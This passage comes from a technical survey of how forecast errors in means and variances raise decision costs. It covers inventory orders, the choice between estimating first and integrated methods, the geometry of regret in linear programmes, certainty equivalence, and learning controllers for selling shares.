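An order that is off by a tenth of a standard deviation raises the cost by about 0.5%, whatever the unit costs. The unit costs matter only through z, which determines how much an error in the standard deviation changes the order. If a missing unit and a surplus unit cost the same, z is zero and a wrong standard deviation doesn't raise the cost. If a missing unit costs 99 and a surplus unit costs 1, z is 2.33 and an error of 5 in the standard deviation raises the cost by about 17%. The approximation is rougher in this case, because the true increase is 11% when the predicted standard deviation is too high and 27% when it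 is too low. An error of 5 in the mean still raises the cost by about 3%.

### Moments estimated from data

When a seller estimates the moments from n independent past demands, the error is random, with a typical size proportional to 1/√n. Because regret grows with the square of the error, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

For Gaussian demand, the sample mean has a variance of σ²/n, the sample standard deviation has a variance of about σ²/(2n), and the two estimates are independent. The variance of the plug-in order is therefore about (1 + z²/2)σ²/n, and the average regret is about 32/n. The average regret is 1.1 with 30 past demands, the same as for an error of 5 in the mean, and 0.3 with 100. Regret varies widely between samples, and with 30 past demands about one seller in twenty would have a regret above 4.

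A conventional worst-case argument does not give this fast rate. Elmachtoub and colleagues first derive a bound by limiting the estimation error uniformly over all parameter values, but that bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. It is loose in the same way as the bound of 2Δ.

There are several ways to turn past data into a decision. Estimate-then-optimise fits a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable, and then takes the plug-in decision. Integrated estimation-optimisation uses the same model but chooses the parameters whose plug-in decision would have given the lowest average cost on the past data. Sample average approximation minimises the average cost over the sample without a model.

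Suppose the model is correct, meaning that some choice of its parameters gives the true distribution. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in large samples, estimate-then-optimise then has the lowest regret and sample average approximation the highest, though ties are possible. The integrated method comes in between, even though it fits the model for the purpose the model will serve. This ordering holds both for average regret and for the probability that regret exceeds any given threshold.

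The proof uses the quadratic expansion to show that n times each method's regret converges to ½NᵀHN, where N is a Gaussian vector whose covariance matrix reflects the method's estimation error. By the Cramér–Rao bound, maximum likelihood has the smallest such matrix in large samples, so it also has the smallest regret. The integrated method has lower regret than sample average approximation because it considers only decisions that the model can produce. If the model can produce every decision near the best one, the two methods perform equally well in large samples.

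The single-product seller is such a case. Suppose the seller knows that the standard deviation is 20 and needs to estimate only the mean. Estimate-then-optimise orders the sample mean plus 25.6, and its average regret is about 18/n. Sample average approximation orders the 90% quantile of past demands. The integrated method orders the same amount, because adjusting the mean can produce any order. Both have an average regret of about 51/n, so they need almost three times as much data to match estimate-then-optimise. Their regret is higher because a sample quantile depends mainly on the few observations near it, whereas the sample mean uses all of them.

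Elmachtoub and colleagues tested the ordering on stock problems in which a missing unit costs 5 and a surplus unit costs 1. With two products and 500 simulated datasets, estimate-then-optimise had the smallest average regret and the lowest chance of large regret, even in small samples. The order was the same for five products with 10 to 50 observations, with and without a limit on total stock, and for a portfolio of two assets.

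They also extended the theory to decisions that depend on observed features, such as a stock order that depends on the weather forecast. Plain sample average approximation doesn't work there because, if no two past days have exactly the same features, it can match each day's decision to that day's outcome, which gives no guidance for a new day. That leaves the two model-based methods, and estimate-then-optimise is again at least as good as the other when the model is correct.

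### When the model is wrong

A model is misspecified if no choice of its parameters gives the true distribution. More data then cannot remove all the error, and the ranking of the three methods by regret reverses. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the regret of sample average approximation still tends to zero. The other two methods can have regret that remains however much data is used, but the integrated method's remaining regret is never larger than the other's.

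The size of the integrated method's advantage depends on whether the model's free parameters can offset its mistake, as they can for a single product. If the seller wrongly believes that the standard deviation is 15, estimate-then-optimise converges to an order 6.4 units too low, with a regret of about 2. The integrated method raises its estimate of the mean until the order is right, and its regret tends to zero. Its estimated mean is then wrong, which makes the fitted model unsuitable for other uses.

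With several products, the compensation can be weak. In one of the 2023 experiments, product j has a mean demand of 3j and a standard deviation of 1, for j from 1 to 5. The model has a single free parameter θ, which sets the mean of product j to jθ, and it assumes standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Orders for the first four products are therefore too high. Lowering θ reduces them, but it reduces the order for the fifth product the most, and that order was already right. With these settings, the permanent regret works out at about 7.6 for estimate-then-optimise and 6.8 for the integrated method, against an optimal cost of 7.5. The integrated method therefore removes only about a tenth of the permanent regret, while dropping the model would remove all of it in the long run.

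Real models are rarely exactly right, so it matters how wrong a model must be before the ordering of the methods changes. Elmachtoub and colleagues tested this in the same five-product problem by gradually moving the assumed standard deviations from the correct values to the wrong ones. Estimate-then-optimise was best when the model was nearly correct, and the ordering gradually reversed as the model got worse. Once the model was clearly wrong, extra data no longer reduced the regret of the two model-based methods.

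The 2023 theorems do not capture this gradual change, because in the limit of unlimited data even a tiny misspecification reverses the ordering. In their 2025 paper, Elmachtoub and colleagues address this by splitting the regret of the two model-based methods into a permanent part, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n. The permanent part is no larger for the integrated method than for estimate-then-optimise. The integrated method also has no 1/√n part, because it converges to the best decision that the model can produce, where small changes in the parameters have no first-order effect on cost. Estimate-then-optimise may converge to parameters where the true cost still has a slope. Sampling errors then raise or lower the regret in proportion to their size, and the quadratic law no longer describes these fluctuations.

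When the model is nearly correct, estimate-then-optimise can still have the advantage on the 1/n part of the regret. That advantage makes very large regrets less likely, up to an error that shrinks as the sample grows. A decision-maker who mainly fears a rare, very bad decision may therefore have reason to estimate first, even if the integrated method has lower regret in the long run.

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare all three methods by letting the model error shrink as the sample grows. The result depends on whether the model error shrinks faster than, at the same rate as, or more slowly than the sampling noise, which is proportional to 1/√n. Here, bias is the systematic error in the decision caused by the wrong model, and variance is the scatter caused by the limited sample.

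| Model error compared with sampling noise | Lowest bias | Lowest variance | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | All negligible | Estimate-then-optimise | Estimate-then-optimise |
| Similar | Sample average approximation | Estimate-then-optimise | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger | Sample average approximation | All negligible | Sample average approximation |

The integrated method falls between the other two wherever the methods differ, so these results do not support using it by default.

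If the single-product seller assumes a standard deviation of 19 when the true value is 20, the average regret of estimate-then-optimise with n past demands is about 0.07 + 18/n, compared with 51/n for the other two methods. Estimating first is therefore better until the seller has about 470 past demands. If the assumed standard deviation is 15, it is better only until the seller has about 19 past demands. The methods tie when the error in the assumed standard deviation is about 22/√n, so a seller with four times as much data can tolerate only half the error.

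The kind of model error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that some misspecifications cause a bias that is negligible compared with the sampling noise. This happens whenever the departure from the model is equivalent, to first order, to a change in the model's parameters, because the fitted parameters can then absorb it. Other departures are harmless because they barely affect the decision.

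Skewed demand is an example. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and it is zero for a Gaussian. By the Cornish–Fisher correction, a small skewness s raises a quantile by about s(z² − 1)/6 standard deviations. With a skewness of 0.5, the 90% quantile rises by about one unit, and a seller who fits a Gaussian pays about 0.1% more than the optimal cost. At the 99% quantile, the same skewness raises the best order by about seven units, and the seller pays roughly 7% more.

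## How the shape of the feasible set decides the loss in linear programmes

The quadratic law for smooth problems holds because the best decision shifts gradually as the forecast changes. In a linear programme, the best decision usually stays the same until the forecast has changed enough to make it jump to a different one.

A linear programme minimises a cost ξᵀx, in which an uncertain coefficient multiplies each decision, over a feasible set with flat sides. Choosing a route, assigning workers to jobs and dividing an order among suppliers can all take this form. The expected cost is

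E[ξᵀx] = μᵀx.

The decision depends only on the forecast mean, so an error in the covariance matrix alone causes no regret. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, adds that when a forecast uses features such as the weather, the relevant mean is the one conditional on those features.

This simplification holds only if the whole decision is made before the outcome is known. Suppose supplier A always charges 10, and supplier B charges 6 or 14 with equal odds. Both have a mean of 10, so a buyer who must commit in advance has no reason to prefer either. If the buyer can pay a fee of 1 to choose after seeing B's price, the average price falls to 8, for a total of 9 with the fee. A buyer whose forecast has the right means but no variance sees no reason to pay the fee, and loses 1 on average. The constraints must also be certain, because a plan that is feasible for average demand can fail when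 demand is higher.

### Corners and their regions

A bounded feasible set with flat sides is a polytope. A linear cost always has a minimum at a corner of the polytope, though other points can tie with it, so only finitely many decisions need comparing.

Suppose a buyer divides an order among suppliers A, B and C, whose mean costs are 10, 12 and 15. The feasible set is a triangle, and each corner represents ordering everything from one supplier. Each corner is optimal for a region of cost vectors. A's region contains every vector in which A is cheapest, and suppliers tie for cheapest on the boundaries between their regions. Multiplying all the costs by the same positive number keeps the vector in the same region, so a forecast that doubles every mean cost causes no regret.

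The size of the forecast error does not affect regret as long as the forecast stays inside the correct region. A forecast of 3, 40 and 90 is badly wrong, but the order still goes to A. With a forecast of 11.01, 10.99 and 15, which is much closer to the truth, the order goes to B and the regret is 2. Predicting 500 for A and 1 for B also gives a regret of 2. Regret is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries.

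A better statistical fit can therefore produce worse decisions. In an example from Liu, one route has a fixed cost of 1, and the mean cost of the other depends on a feature x and crosses 1 near x = 1. The least-squares line fits the data well but puts the crossing near x = 4. A line with a much poorer fit puts it near x = 1 and leads to nearly optimal choices. Adding 5 to the uncertain cost wherever x is below 1 would shift the cost distribution by a large Wasserstein distance without changing any of the best decisions, because the uncertain route is already the more expensive one there.

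*Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) gives a formula for the distance from a cost vector to each boundary of its region. The distance to the boundary with a neighbouring corner is the extra cost of moving from the optimal corner to that neighbour, divided by the length of the edge between them. For the buyer, switching from A to B costs 2 more and the edge has length √2, so the boundary with B is 1.41 away. The boundary with C is 3.54 away. Any forecast within 1.41 of the true means therefore leads to the right supplier.

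The smallest of these distances is the distance to degeneracy, which a forecaster can calculate from the prediction alone. If the forecast is 11, 14 and 15, the nearest boundary is 2.12 away, so a forecaster who can guarantee an error below 2 knows the decision is right without knowing the true means.

The same geometry applies to problems with whole-number decisions, as long as the objective is linear and there are finitely many feasible plans. Each plan that can be optimal has its own region of cost vectors.

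### The cost of crossing a boundary

The regret of a wrong corner is at most the mean error times the change in the decision. For a linear cost, the forecast understates the expected cost of a decision x by (μ − μ̂)ᵀx. By the earlier bound for errors of any size, regret is at most this error at x̂ minus the same error at x*. Hence

regret ≤ (μ − μ̂)ᵀ(x̂ − x*) ≤ ‖μ − μ̂‖ × ‖x̂ − x*‖.

Aldridge turns the first inequality into an exact formula. Move the forecast in a straight line towards the truth, with μₛ = μ̂ + s(μ − μ̂), and let x(μₛ) be the best decision at each point. Then

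regret = ∫₀¹ (μ − μ̂)ᵀ(x̂ − x(μₛ)) ds.

Aldridge states the identity for any predicted and realised costs. Replacing the realised cost with the true mean gives regret as defined here. The integrand starts at zero, never falls, and ends at the value of the first bound.

Suppose the buyer's forecast is 16, 13 and 12, so that the whole order goes to C. The path to the true costs of 10, 12 and 15 passes through all three regions:

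| Part of the path | Cheapest supplier | Quantity under the integral | Contribution to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | C | 0 | 0 |
| 25% to 60% | B | 4 | 1.4 |
| 60% to 100% | A | 9 | 3.6 |

The contributions add up to 5, the true difference between C and A. The first bound gives 9 and the product of lengths gives 9.6. The bound is loose because it applies the final change of decision along the whole path.

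The formula also holds when the cost includes a known non-linear term. If the best decision is a linear function of the predicted costs plus a constant, the integrand rises linearly and regret is exactly half the first bound. Curvature is constant in this case, so the smooth quadratic law is exact. In a linear programme, the integrand rises in steps instead.

The buyer's decision does not change over the first quarter of the path, so the bound can be cut by a quarter, to 6.75. Aldridge uses the same reasoning to define a decision-stability margin for the spread of outcomes around their mean. If every outcome is shrunk towards the mean and the spread then grows back, the margin is the largest fraction of the full spread at which the decision that is best for the mean is, on average, still unaffected. For the buyer facing a price distributed uniformly between −2 and 1, the mean of −0.5 lies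 0.5 from the switching price of zero and outcomes reach 1.5 from the mean, so the margin is one third. For unbounded outcomes, such as Gaussian ones, it is typically zero.

### Why the covariance identity concerns the gap

Aldridge's main result comes from taking the mean as the forecast and each outcome in turn as the truth, then averaging. With ξₛ = μ + s(ξ − μ),

gap = −∫₀¹ Cov(ξₛ, x(ξₛ))/s ds ≤ −Cov(ξ, x(ξ)).

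Here Cov is the sum of the covariances between each coefficient and the matching component of the decision. In the price example, the upper bound is 1/3, the stability margin lowers it to 2/9, and the actual gap is 1/6.

*Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026), an earlier version of the work, explicitly distinguishes this gap, which both versions call regret, from the loss caused by a trained predictor. The covariance in the formula is between the true costs and the decisions that are optimal in hindsight, so an error in a predicted covariance matrix does not affect it. The earlier version also gives twice the correct gap for quadratic programmes because it omits the quadratic part of the cost from the comparison.

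Aldridge's shortest-path simulations make it possible to separate the gap from the regret. They use a grid with 40 road segments and 70 possible routes, with costs that depend on five features through a polynomial. One forecaster knows the exact mean cost given the features, so its entire loss against hindsight is gap. Another fits a linear model by least squares to 1,000 past cases. The difference between their losses is the second forecaster's regret:

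| Degree of the polynomial | Loss with exact means | Loss with the linear model | Regret | Regret as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.89 | 3.92 | 0.03 | 1% |
| 4 | 37.5 | 49.1 | 11.6 | 24% |
| 8 | 5,462 | 14,849 | 9,387 | 63% |

Better forecasting could remove only about 1% of the loss at degree 1, where the linear model is correct, but most of it at degree 8.

### Why average regret is still quadratic

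In a single case, regret jumps. A firm that solves many cases with different true means sees something smoother when it averages over them.

Suppose a buyer chooses between two suppliers each day. Let q be the true mean cost of B minus that of A, and suppose the forecast overstates this difference by a small amount e. The buyer makes a mistake only when q lies between −e and 0, because B is then cheaper but looks dearer. The mistake costs |q|, which is at most e. If p(q) is the density of q across days,

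average regret = ∫ from −e to 0 of |q| p(q) dq ≈ ½ p(0) e².

The integral is the area of a triangle with base e and height e, multiplied by the density near the tie. If q is spread evenly between −10 and 10, an error of 1 changes the decision on 5% of days, with an average loss of 0.5 on those days, so the average regret over all days is 0.025. An error of 2 doubles both the number of mistakes and their average loss, which raises the average regret to 0.1.

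Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues extend this argument to any polytope. Let q now be the vector of true mean costs, with density p(q) across cases, and let W stand for a boundary between two regions. For small errors,

average regret ≈ ½ Σ over W of ∫ over W of p(q) × ‖d‖ × e⊥(q)² dq.

The density p(q) measures how many cases lie close to the boundary. The length ‖d‖ is the distance between the two corners that the boundary separates, so a switch to a very different plan adds more to the loss. The last factor is the square of e⊥, the component of the mean error perpendicular to the boundary. An error parallel to the boundary adds no loss, because it does not move the forecast closer to a different decision.

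Places where three or more regions meet contribute only a term of order e³ to the expected loss. A case is affected only if it lies within about e of the meeting place in two independent directions, which happens with probability proportional to e², and the resulting mistake causes a loss proportional to e.

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tested the law on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, with two million cost vectors for each. They plotted average regret against the size of the error on logarithmic scales, where an exact quadratic law gives a slope of 2. The fitted slopes ranged from 1.980 to 2.016. The fit got worse as the errors grew, as expected of a local law.

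The quadratic law holds only if the true means have a smooth density near the boundaries and the forecast error also varies smoothly. If q is instead −0.5 every day, overstating it by 0.4 causes no regret, while overstating it by 0.6 causes a regret of 0.5 every time. The quadratic average is therefore relevant to a planner who solves thousands of different problems, but a planner who solves one important problem once should look at the distance to the nearest boundary.

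### Bias, sampling noise and a battery

Some forecasters generate M random scenarios and use their average as the predicted mean. The error then consists of a bias b, which more scenarios cannot remove, and sampling noise with covariance matrix Σ/M. For small errors, Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues split the average regret in the same way:

average regret ≈ ½E[bᵀKb] + E[tr(KΣ)]/(2M).

The matrix K gives more weight to errors that point across nearby boundaries. Exact boundaries have no volume, so the formula widens them into thin bands by adding a small quadratic penalty to the linear programme. The penalty makes the decision move continuously from one corner to the next. The calculation needs one projection onto the feasible set for each case. With the smallest penalty tested, the result was within 0.016% of the exact curvature.

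Here Σ describes the scatter of the generated scenarios, and it affects regret only because the number of scenarios, M, is finite. With unlimited scenarios, a generator with the right mean and a wrong covariance matrix would cause no regret. When the total number of scenarios is limited, the best number for each case is proportional to the square root of its decision-relevant variance, tr(KΣ), so a case with four times as much of this variance as another gets twice as many scenarios.

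They applied this rule to a battery that buys and sells electricity over 24 hours at Californian prices. It stores 4 MWh and returns about 0.9 MWh for each MWh it buys. One scenario generator moves all prices up or down together by $1.88 per MWh. The other raises evening prices by $3.04 and lowers early-morning prices by $2.53, or does the reverse. The two have the same total variance, but a common price rise lowers the profit from buying 1 MWh in the morning and selling it in the evening by only about $0.18, while the second generator's price changes alter that profit by about $5.30.

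The rule gave most of the scenarios to the cases where the gap between morning and evening prices was uncertain. Average regret was 30.8% lower than when every case got the same number of scenarios. The set-up favours the rule because one generator is much more relevant to the decision than the other and neither is biased. With a biased generator, the same reallocation would remove a smaller share of the regret.

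### Curved feasible sets

A small error can move the decision a long way because the feasible set has corners. If the set is round, the best decision slides along its edge as the costs change. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2019) studies strongly convex sets, whose surfaces curve outwards by at least a fixed amount κ everywhere. A disc of radius r has κ = 1/r. A limit on a portfolio's variance can also produce such a set.

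On a strongly convex set, moving a distance τ from the best decision raises the cost by at least ½κ‖μ‖τ². The shape of the set therefore supplies the growth condition, even though the cost itself is linear. Applying this inequality to the true and predicted costs and adding the results gives

‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ ‖μ̂ − μ‖/(κm),

where m is the length of the shorter of the two mean vectors. Multiplying by the mean error, as in the bound for corners, gives

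regret ≤ ‖μ̂ − μ‖²/(κm).

This holds in every single case, without any averaging.

Suppose the feasible set is either a disc of radius 1 or a square with sides of length 2, both centred on zero. The first mean cost is 10, and the second is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10. The forecast is correct for the first and 1 too low for the second. On the disc, the regret averages about 0.035 and never exceeds about 0.05. On the square, the decision is right in 95% of cases. In the other 5%, the regret averages 1 and can reach 2, so the overall average is 0.05. The two averages are similar, but a planner who fears a single large loss would much prefer the disc.

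The constant in the curved bound grows as the costs approach zero. On the disc, if the true costs are (0.1, 0) and the predicted ones are (−0.1, 0), the decision moves to the opposite side and the regret is 0.2, the same as the error. This regret is small in absolute terms because, with costs this small, the best and worst decisions differ by only 0.2.

Curvature also makes it easier to train a forecaster for the decision. For a polytope, the gradient of the decision loss is zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods can't be used to minimise it directly, and researchers often minimise a convex substitute instead. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) compares how close the substitute loss must be to its minimum to guarantee a regret of at most ε. The gap must be of order ε² for polytopes, but only of order ε for a class of smoothly curved sets. Ignoring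 constants, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 requires a gap of 0.0001 for polytopes and 0.01 for the curved sets.

### Margins and the speed of learning

With a polytope, the speed at which more data reduces regret depends on how often near-ties occur. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, measure the lead of the best corner over the next best, in expected cost. Their margin condition limits the probability of a small lead:

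Prob(0 < lead ≤ δ) ≤ (γδ)^α for every δ > 0,

where γ is a constant. A larger α means fewer near-ties. An error of size e can change the decision only where the lead is at most a multiple of e, and the resulting regret is also at most a multiple of e. Average regret is therefore at most proportional to e^α × e, or e^(1+α).

When α = 1, the guarantee is the quadratic law. This holds, for example, if the features have a bounded density and the mean costs are linear in them. When α = 0, the condition excludes no cases and the guarantee is only proportional to the error. If the lead never falls below some fixed amount, α can be arbitrarily large, because sufficiently small errors never change a decision.

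An estimate from n observations typically has an error of order 1/√n, so estimate-then-optimise has an average regret of order n^(−(1+α)/2). For this, the estimate must be accurate at almost every value of the features, since a good average could hide large errors near a boundary. The integrated method, which picks the model whose decisions would have cost least on past data, has a slower guaranteed rate whenever α is positive:

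| α | Estimate-then-optimise | Integrated method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) |
| 2 | n^(−3/2) | n^(−3/4) |

These rates leave out logarithmic factors and assume a correct model. At α = 1, reducing the regret by a factor of 100 takes about 100 times as much data with estimate-then-optimise and about 1,000 times as much with the integrated method. The two methods' regrets differed only by a constant factor in the stock-ordering problem, but in a linear programme their ratio grows with the sample size.

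A simple example from Hu and colleagues shows why estimate-then-optimise has the advantage. A feature X is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and equals the true mean cost, and the decision can be any number from −1 to 1. The best decision is 1 when X is negative and −1 when it is positive. A model that switches at θ instead of 0 has regret θ²/2. Estimating θ by least squares gives an average regret of σ²/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the sample size. The integrated method cannot distinguish switching points that lie between the same two neighbouring past values of X, because they would have led to the same past decisions. In 500 simulations at each sample size, regret fell as n^(−1.02) for estimate-then-optimise and n^(−0.669) for the integrated method, close to the predicted exponents of −1 and −2/3.

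As in smooth problems, a wrong model can reverse the ranking of estimating first and the integrated method. Hu and colleagues compared the two on a shortest-path problem with 40 road segments, using a convex substitute for the integrated method, which was too hard to solve exactly. Estimating first did better when the linear model included the right terms and worse when it left them out. It also did better with a flexible kernel model, which can approximate many shapes, and performed almost as well as with the correct model. A planner with plenty of data may therefore do better to use a more flexible forecast than to train a rigid one on the decision loss.

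El Balghiti and colleagues use margins for a different purpose. They bound how far a model's average loss on new cases can exceed its average loss on n past cases, for all models in a class at once. These bounds shrink like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, for both polytopes and curved sets. For polytopes, they grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of corners, which matters because that number can be exponential in the number of decisions. For curved sets, a small change in the prediction can change the decision sharply only when the predicted costs are near zero, so the margin version penalises predictions in that region. For suitably restricted linear models, the resulting bound no longer grows with the number of features, though its rate in n stays the same.

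Near-ties are also where new data is worth paying for. Liu, Grigas and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization*, consider a retailer who sets personal prices and can pay for surveys of how likely customers are to buy. Their algorithm surveys everyone at first, then only customers whose predicted revenues are so close to a boundary that a small correction could change the best price. In simulated pricing and shortest-path problems, it led to better decisions than ordinary learning with the same number of observed outcomes. The proof that it needs fewer surveys requires conditions on the noise and the features, because few surveys can be skipped when most cases are near-ties.

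## When errors in variances and correlations cost little

In a linear programme, a wrong covariance matrix causes no regret because the expected cost depends only on means. Many quadratic problems have the same property, even though uncertainty does raise their expected cost. Suppose a planner pays (x − ξ)² for missing an uncertain target ξ. The expected cost is

E[(x − ξ)²] = (x − μ)² + σ².

The variance adds the same amount to the cost of every decision, so the best decision is x = μ whatever the variance. If the true mean is 100 and the true standard deviation is 20, a forecast with the right mean and a standard deviation of 10 predicts a cost of 100 instead of 400 but leads to the same decision.

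### Certainty equivalence

The general version allows several decisions and several uncertain quantities:

c(x, ξ) = ½xᵀHx + xᵀ(Bξ + b) + r(ξ).

The matrix H is the curvature of the cost, B converts outcomes into changes in marginal cost, b is a known vector, and r(ξ) is any cost that does not depend on the decision. Averaging over ξ gives

C(x) = ½xᵀHx + xᵀ(Bμ + b) + E[r(ξ)].

The covariance matrix can affect only the last term, which does not contain x. If the decision is free and the cost curves upwards in every direction, the best decision is −H⁻¹(Bμ + b). If x must satisfy constraints that are known in advance, the best decision is different but still depends only on μ. In the unconstrained case, the quadratic law for regret is exact for errors of any size:

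regret = ½(μ̂ − μ)ᵀBᵀH⁻¹B(μ̂ − μ).

This property is called certainty equivalence. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a survey of monetary economics, credits the theorem to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957, and gives its conditions as a linear model, a quadratic loss and additive disturbances. The harder part of their work concerned plans over several periods, in which later decisions can respond to earlier outcomes. The planner then needs a rule for using new information as well as a first decision. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, calls such a rule a strategy. In a later lecture, he explains that the planner can find the best strategy by first solving the problem as if there were no uncertainty, and then replacing the unknown quantities in the solution with their expected values.

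According to Klein, a historian of the period, the theorem came out of a project that Simon and colleagues at Carnegie did for the US Office of Naval Research. They were studying production planning at a paint factory with about 1,500 regular products and large seasonal swings in sales. They wanted rules that managers could calculate with the limited computing power of the 1950s, and quadratic costs gave linear rules. The rules needed only expected demand, which the team forecast with weighted averages of past sales.

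However, a quadratic cost is often an approximation, and it can hide the importance of the variance. In the stock-ordering problem, a quadratic cost with a target surplus of 25.6 units gives the best order when the standard deviation is 20. If the standard deviation doubles to 40, the quadratic rule still adds 25.6 units to the mean, but the best order is 51.3 units above it. The seller's regret is then about 18.5, or 26% of the optimal cost.

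The misstated cost can also matter when the planner has an alternative outside the quadratic problem. Suppose the planner with the uncertain target could pay a contractor 250 to take over the task. The forecast cost of doing it in-house is 100, so the planner turns the contractor down and pays 400 on average. The regret is 150, even though the planner made the best possible in-house decision.

### Where certainty equivalence fails

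Uncertainty about the effect of a decision is different from additive uncertainty. Brainard showed in 1967, as *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* recounts, that a policy-maker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should use less of it than certainty equivalence suggests. Suppose the aim is to raise some quantity by 10, and each unit of policy raises it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the cost is the squared miss, the expected cost of x units is

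(x − 10)² + 0.25x².

The variance now multiplies x², so it changes the decision. The best choice is 8 units, with an expected cost of 20. A policy-maker who ignores the variance uses 10 units and has an expected cost of 25. Objectives that penalise the variance of the outcome, such as those in portfolio choice, also multiply the covariance matrix by the decision.

Errors in the variances and correlations of random coefficients do no harm if the cost is linear in the quantities the coefficients multiply. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives an example in which random coefficients multiply both the state of a system and the decision. The optimal cost is linear in the state, and the best policy uses only the means of the coefficients.

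Certainty equivalence can also fail when later decisions are constrained. Suppose a firm makes one batch before it knows demand and a second batch afterwards to cover any shortfall. Each batch costs the square of its size. If demand is 8 or 12 with equal odds, the best first batch is 5, as it would be if demand were certain to be 10. If demand is 0 or 20 with equal odds, the mean is still 10, but the firm can't make a negative batch when demand is 0. The best first batch is then 6.7, with an expected cost of 133.3. A first batch of 5 has an expected cost of 137.5, about 3% more.

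Certainty equivalence holds in this example as long as every possible demand requires a second batch. When the limit binds for only some outcomes, the remaining cost is no longer a single quadratic function, and its average depends on the spread. For problems with constraints, *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) gives an algorithm that works backwards from the last decision to find the starting states from which the certainty-equivalent decision is still optimal.

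### Controllers that learn the mean

Linear-quadratic control applies the same idea to a system that a controller steers over many periods. The next state is a linear function of the current state, the control and a random disturbance, and the cost is quadratic in the states and controls. If the disturbances are independent and the controller knows their means, the best control at time t is

uₜ = Kₜxₜ + Hₜμ,

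where xₜ is the current state and μ lists the mean disturbances of all periods. The matrices Kₜ and Hₜ depend on the system and its costs but not on the disturbances, and Hₜμ combines only current and future means.

A controller that doesn't know μ must put something else in place of Hₜμ. Call this ψₜ. Fiechtner and Blanchet show that, with a known starting state,

regret = Σₜ E[(ψₜ − Hₜμ)ᵀMₜ(ψₜ − Hₜμ)],

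where Mₜ measures how sharply the remaining cost curves as the control changes. Regret is therefore a weighted squared error in predicting one combination of means. An error in μ that leaves this combination unchanged costs nothing. If the controller never revises its forecast, ψₜ is Hₜμ̂ and the covariance matrix does not enter the regret at all.

The covariance matrix does matter to a controller that revises its forecast from past disturbances, because those disturbances are noisy. Suppose the cost in each period is (u − w)², where the disturbance w has a standard deviation of 20, and the original forecast of its mean is typically off by 5. After 16 periods, the average of the past disturbances is also typically off by 5. Weighting the forecast and this average equally leads to an average regret of 12.5 in the next period, against 25 for using either alone. A controller that assumes a standard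 deviation of 10 gives the past disturbances 80% of the weight, and its average regret is 17. The wrong standard deviation has added 4.5, about 1% of the total cost of the period.

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity*, look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all means and covariances within a given Gelbrich distance of the forecast. When there are several decisions, that policy is the plug-in policy plus a correction based on the average of past disturbances. With only one decision there are no past disturbances to learn from, and the policy is the plug-in decision.

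Their experiment simulates selling one million shares, starting at $100 each, in 20 trades. Each sale lowers the price, partly for that trade only and partly for good, and the seller also pays a penalty for holding unsold shares. Apart from the effect of sales, the forecast price change between trades has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $0.12. The plug-in policy is a fixed schedule of sales. The learning policy sells faster after the price falls, and can go short before buying back. After the price rises, it can buy more shares before selling them all by the deadline.

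The formulas in the paper and its published results imply the following regrets, in millions of dollars:

| True mean price change | True standard deviation | Fixed schedule | Learning policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.37 |
| +0.10 or −0.10 | 0.12 | 1.39 | 0.40 |

A $0.10 error in the mean costs the fixed schedule $1.39 million, while an error of the same size in the standard deviation has no effect on it, even though the Gelbrich distance is the same for both. The learning policy loses something even when the forecast is right, because it reacts to noise, and it loses more when prices are more volatile. This comparison depends on the holding penalty, which uses the forecast variance even when the true variance is different. If the penalty used the true variance, a seller with the wrong variance would also sell at the wrong speed.

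With one asset, the worst-case regret over all moments within 0.10 of the forecast is $1.39 million for the fixed schedule and $0.44 million for the learning policy. With four correlated assets, it is $3.14 million for the fixed schedule and $0.93 million for the learning policy. A policy that minimises the worst expected cost instead of the worst regret has a slightly higher worst-case regret than the fixed schedule, at $1.54 million for one asset.

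The later paper by Fiechtner and Blanchet lets the mean and variance drift during the sale. It compares the same fixed schedule with two learning policies, one built for a constant mean and the other for a drifting one. All figures are in millions of dollars:

| Policy | Value of the sale if the forecast is right | Worst regret, constant moments | Worst regret, drifting moments |
|---|---|---|---|
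| Fixed schedule | 99.888 | 1.386 | 2.153 |
| Learns a constant mean | 99.776 | 0.438 | 2.258 |
| Learns a drifting mean | 99.761 | 0.823 | 1.019 |

When the moments can drift, the policy built to learn a constant mean has a slightly higher worst-case regret than the fixed schedule, because it gives old price changes as much weight as new ones. The policy built for drift gives recent changes the most weight and halves the worst-case regret, but it costs $0.13 million if the original forecast was right. These are worst cases calculated in a model, so they do not measure how often the extra effort would be worthwhile with real prices.

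### Two-stage problems with uncertain prices

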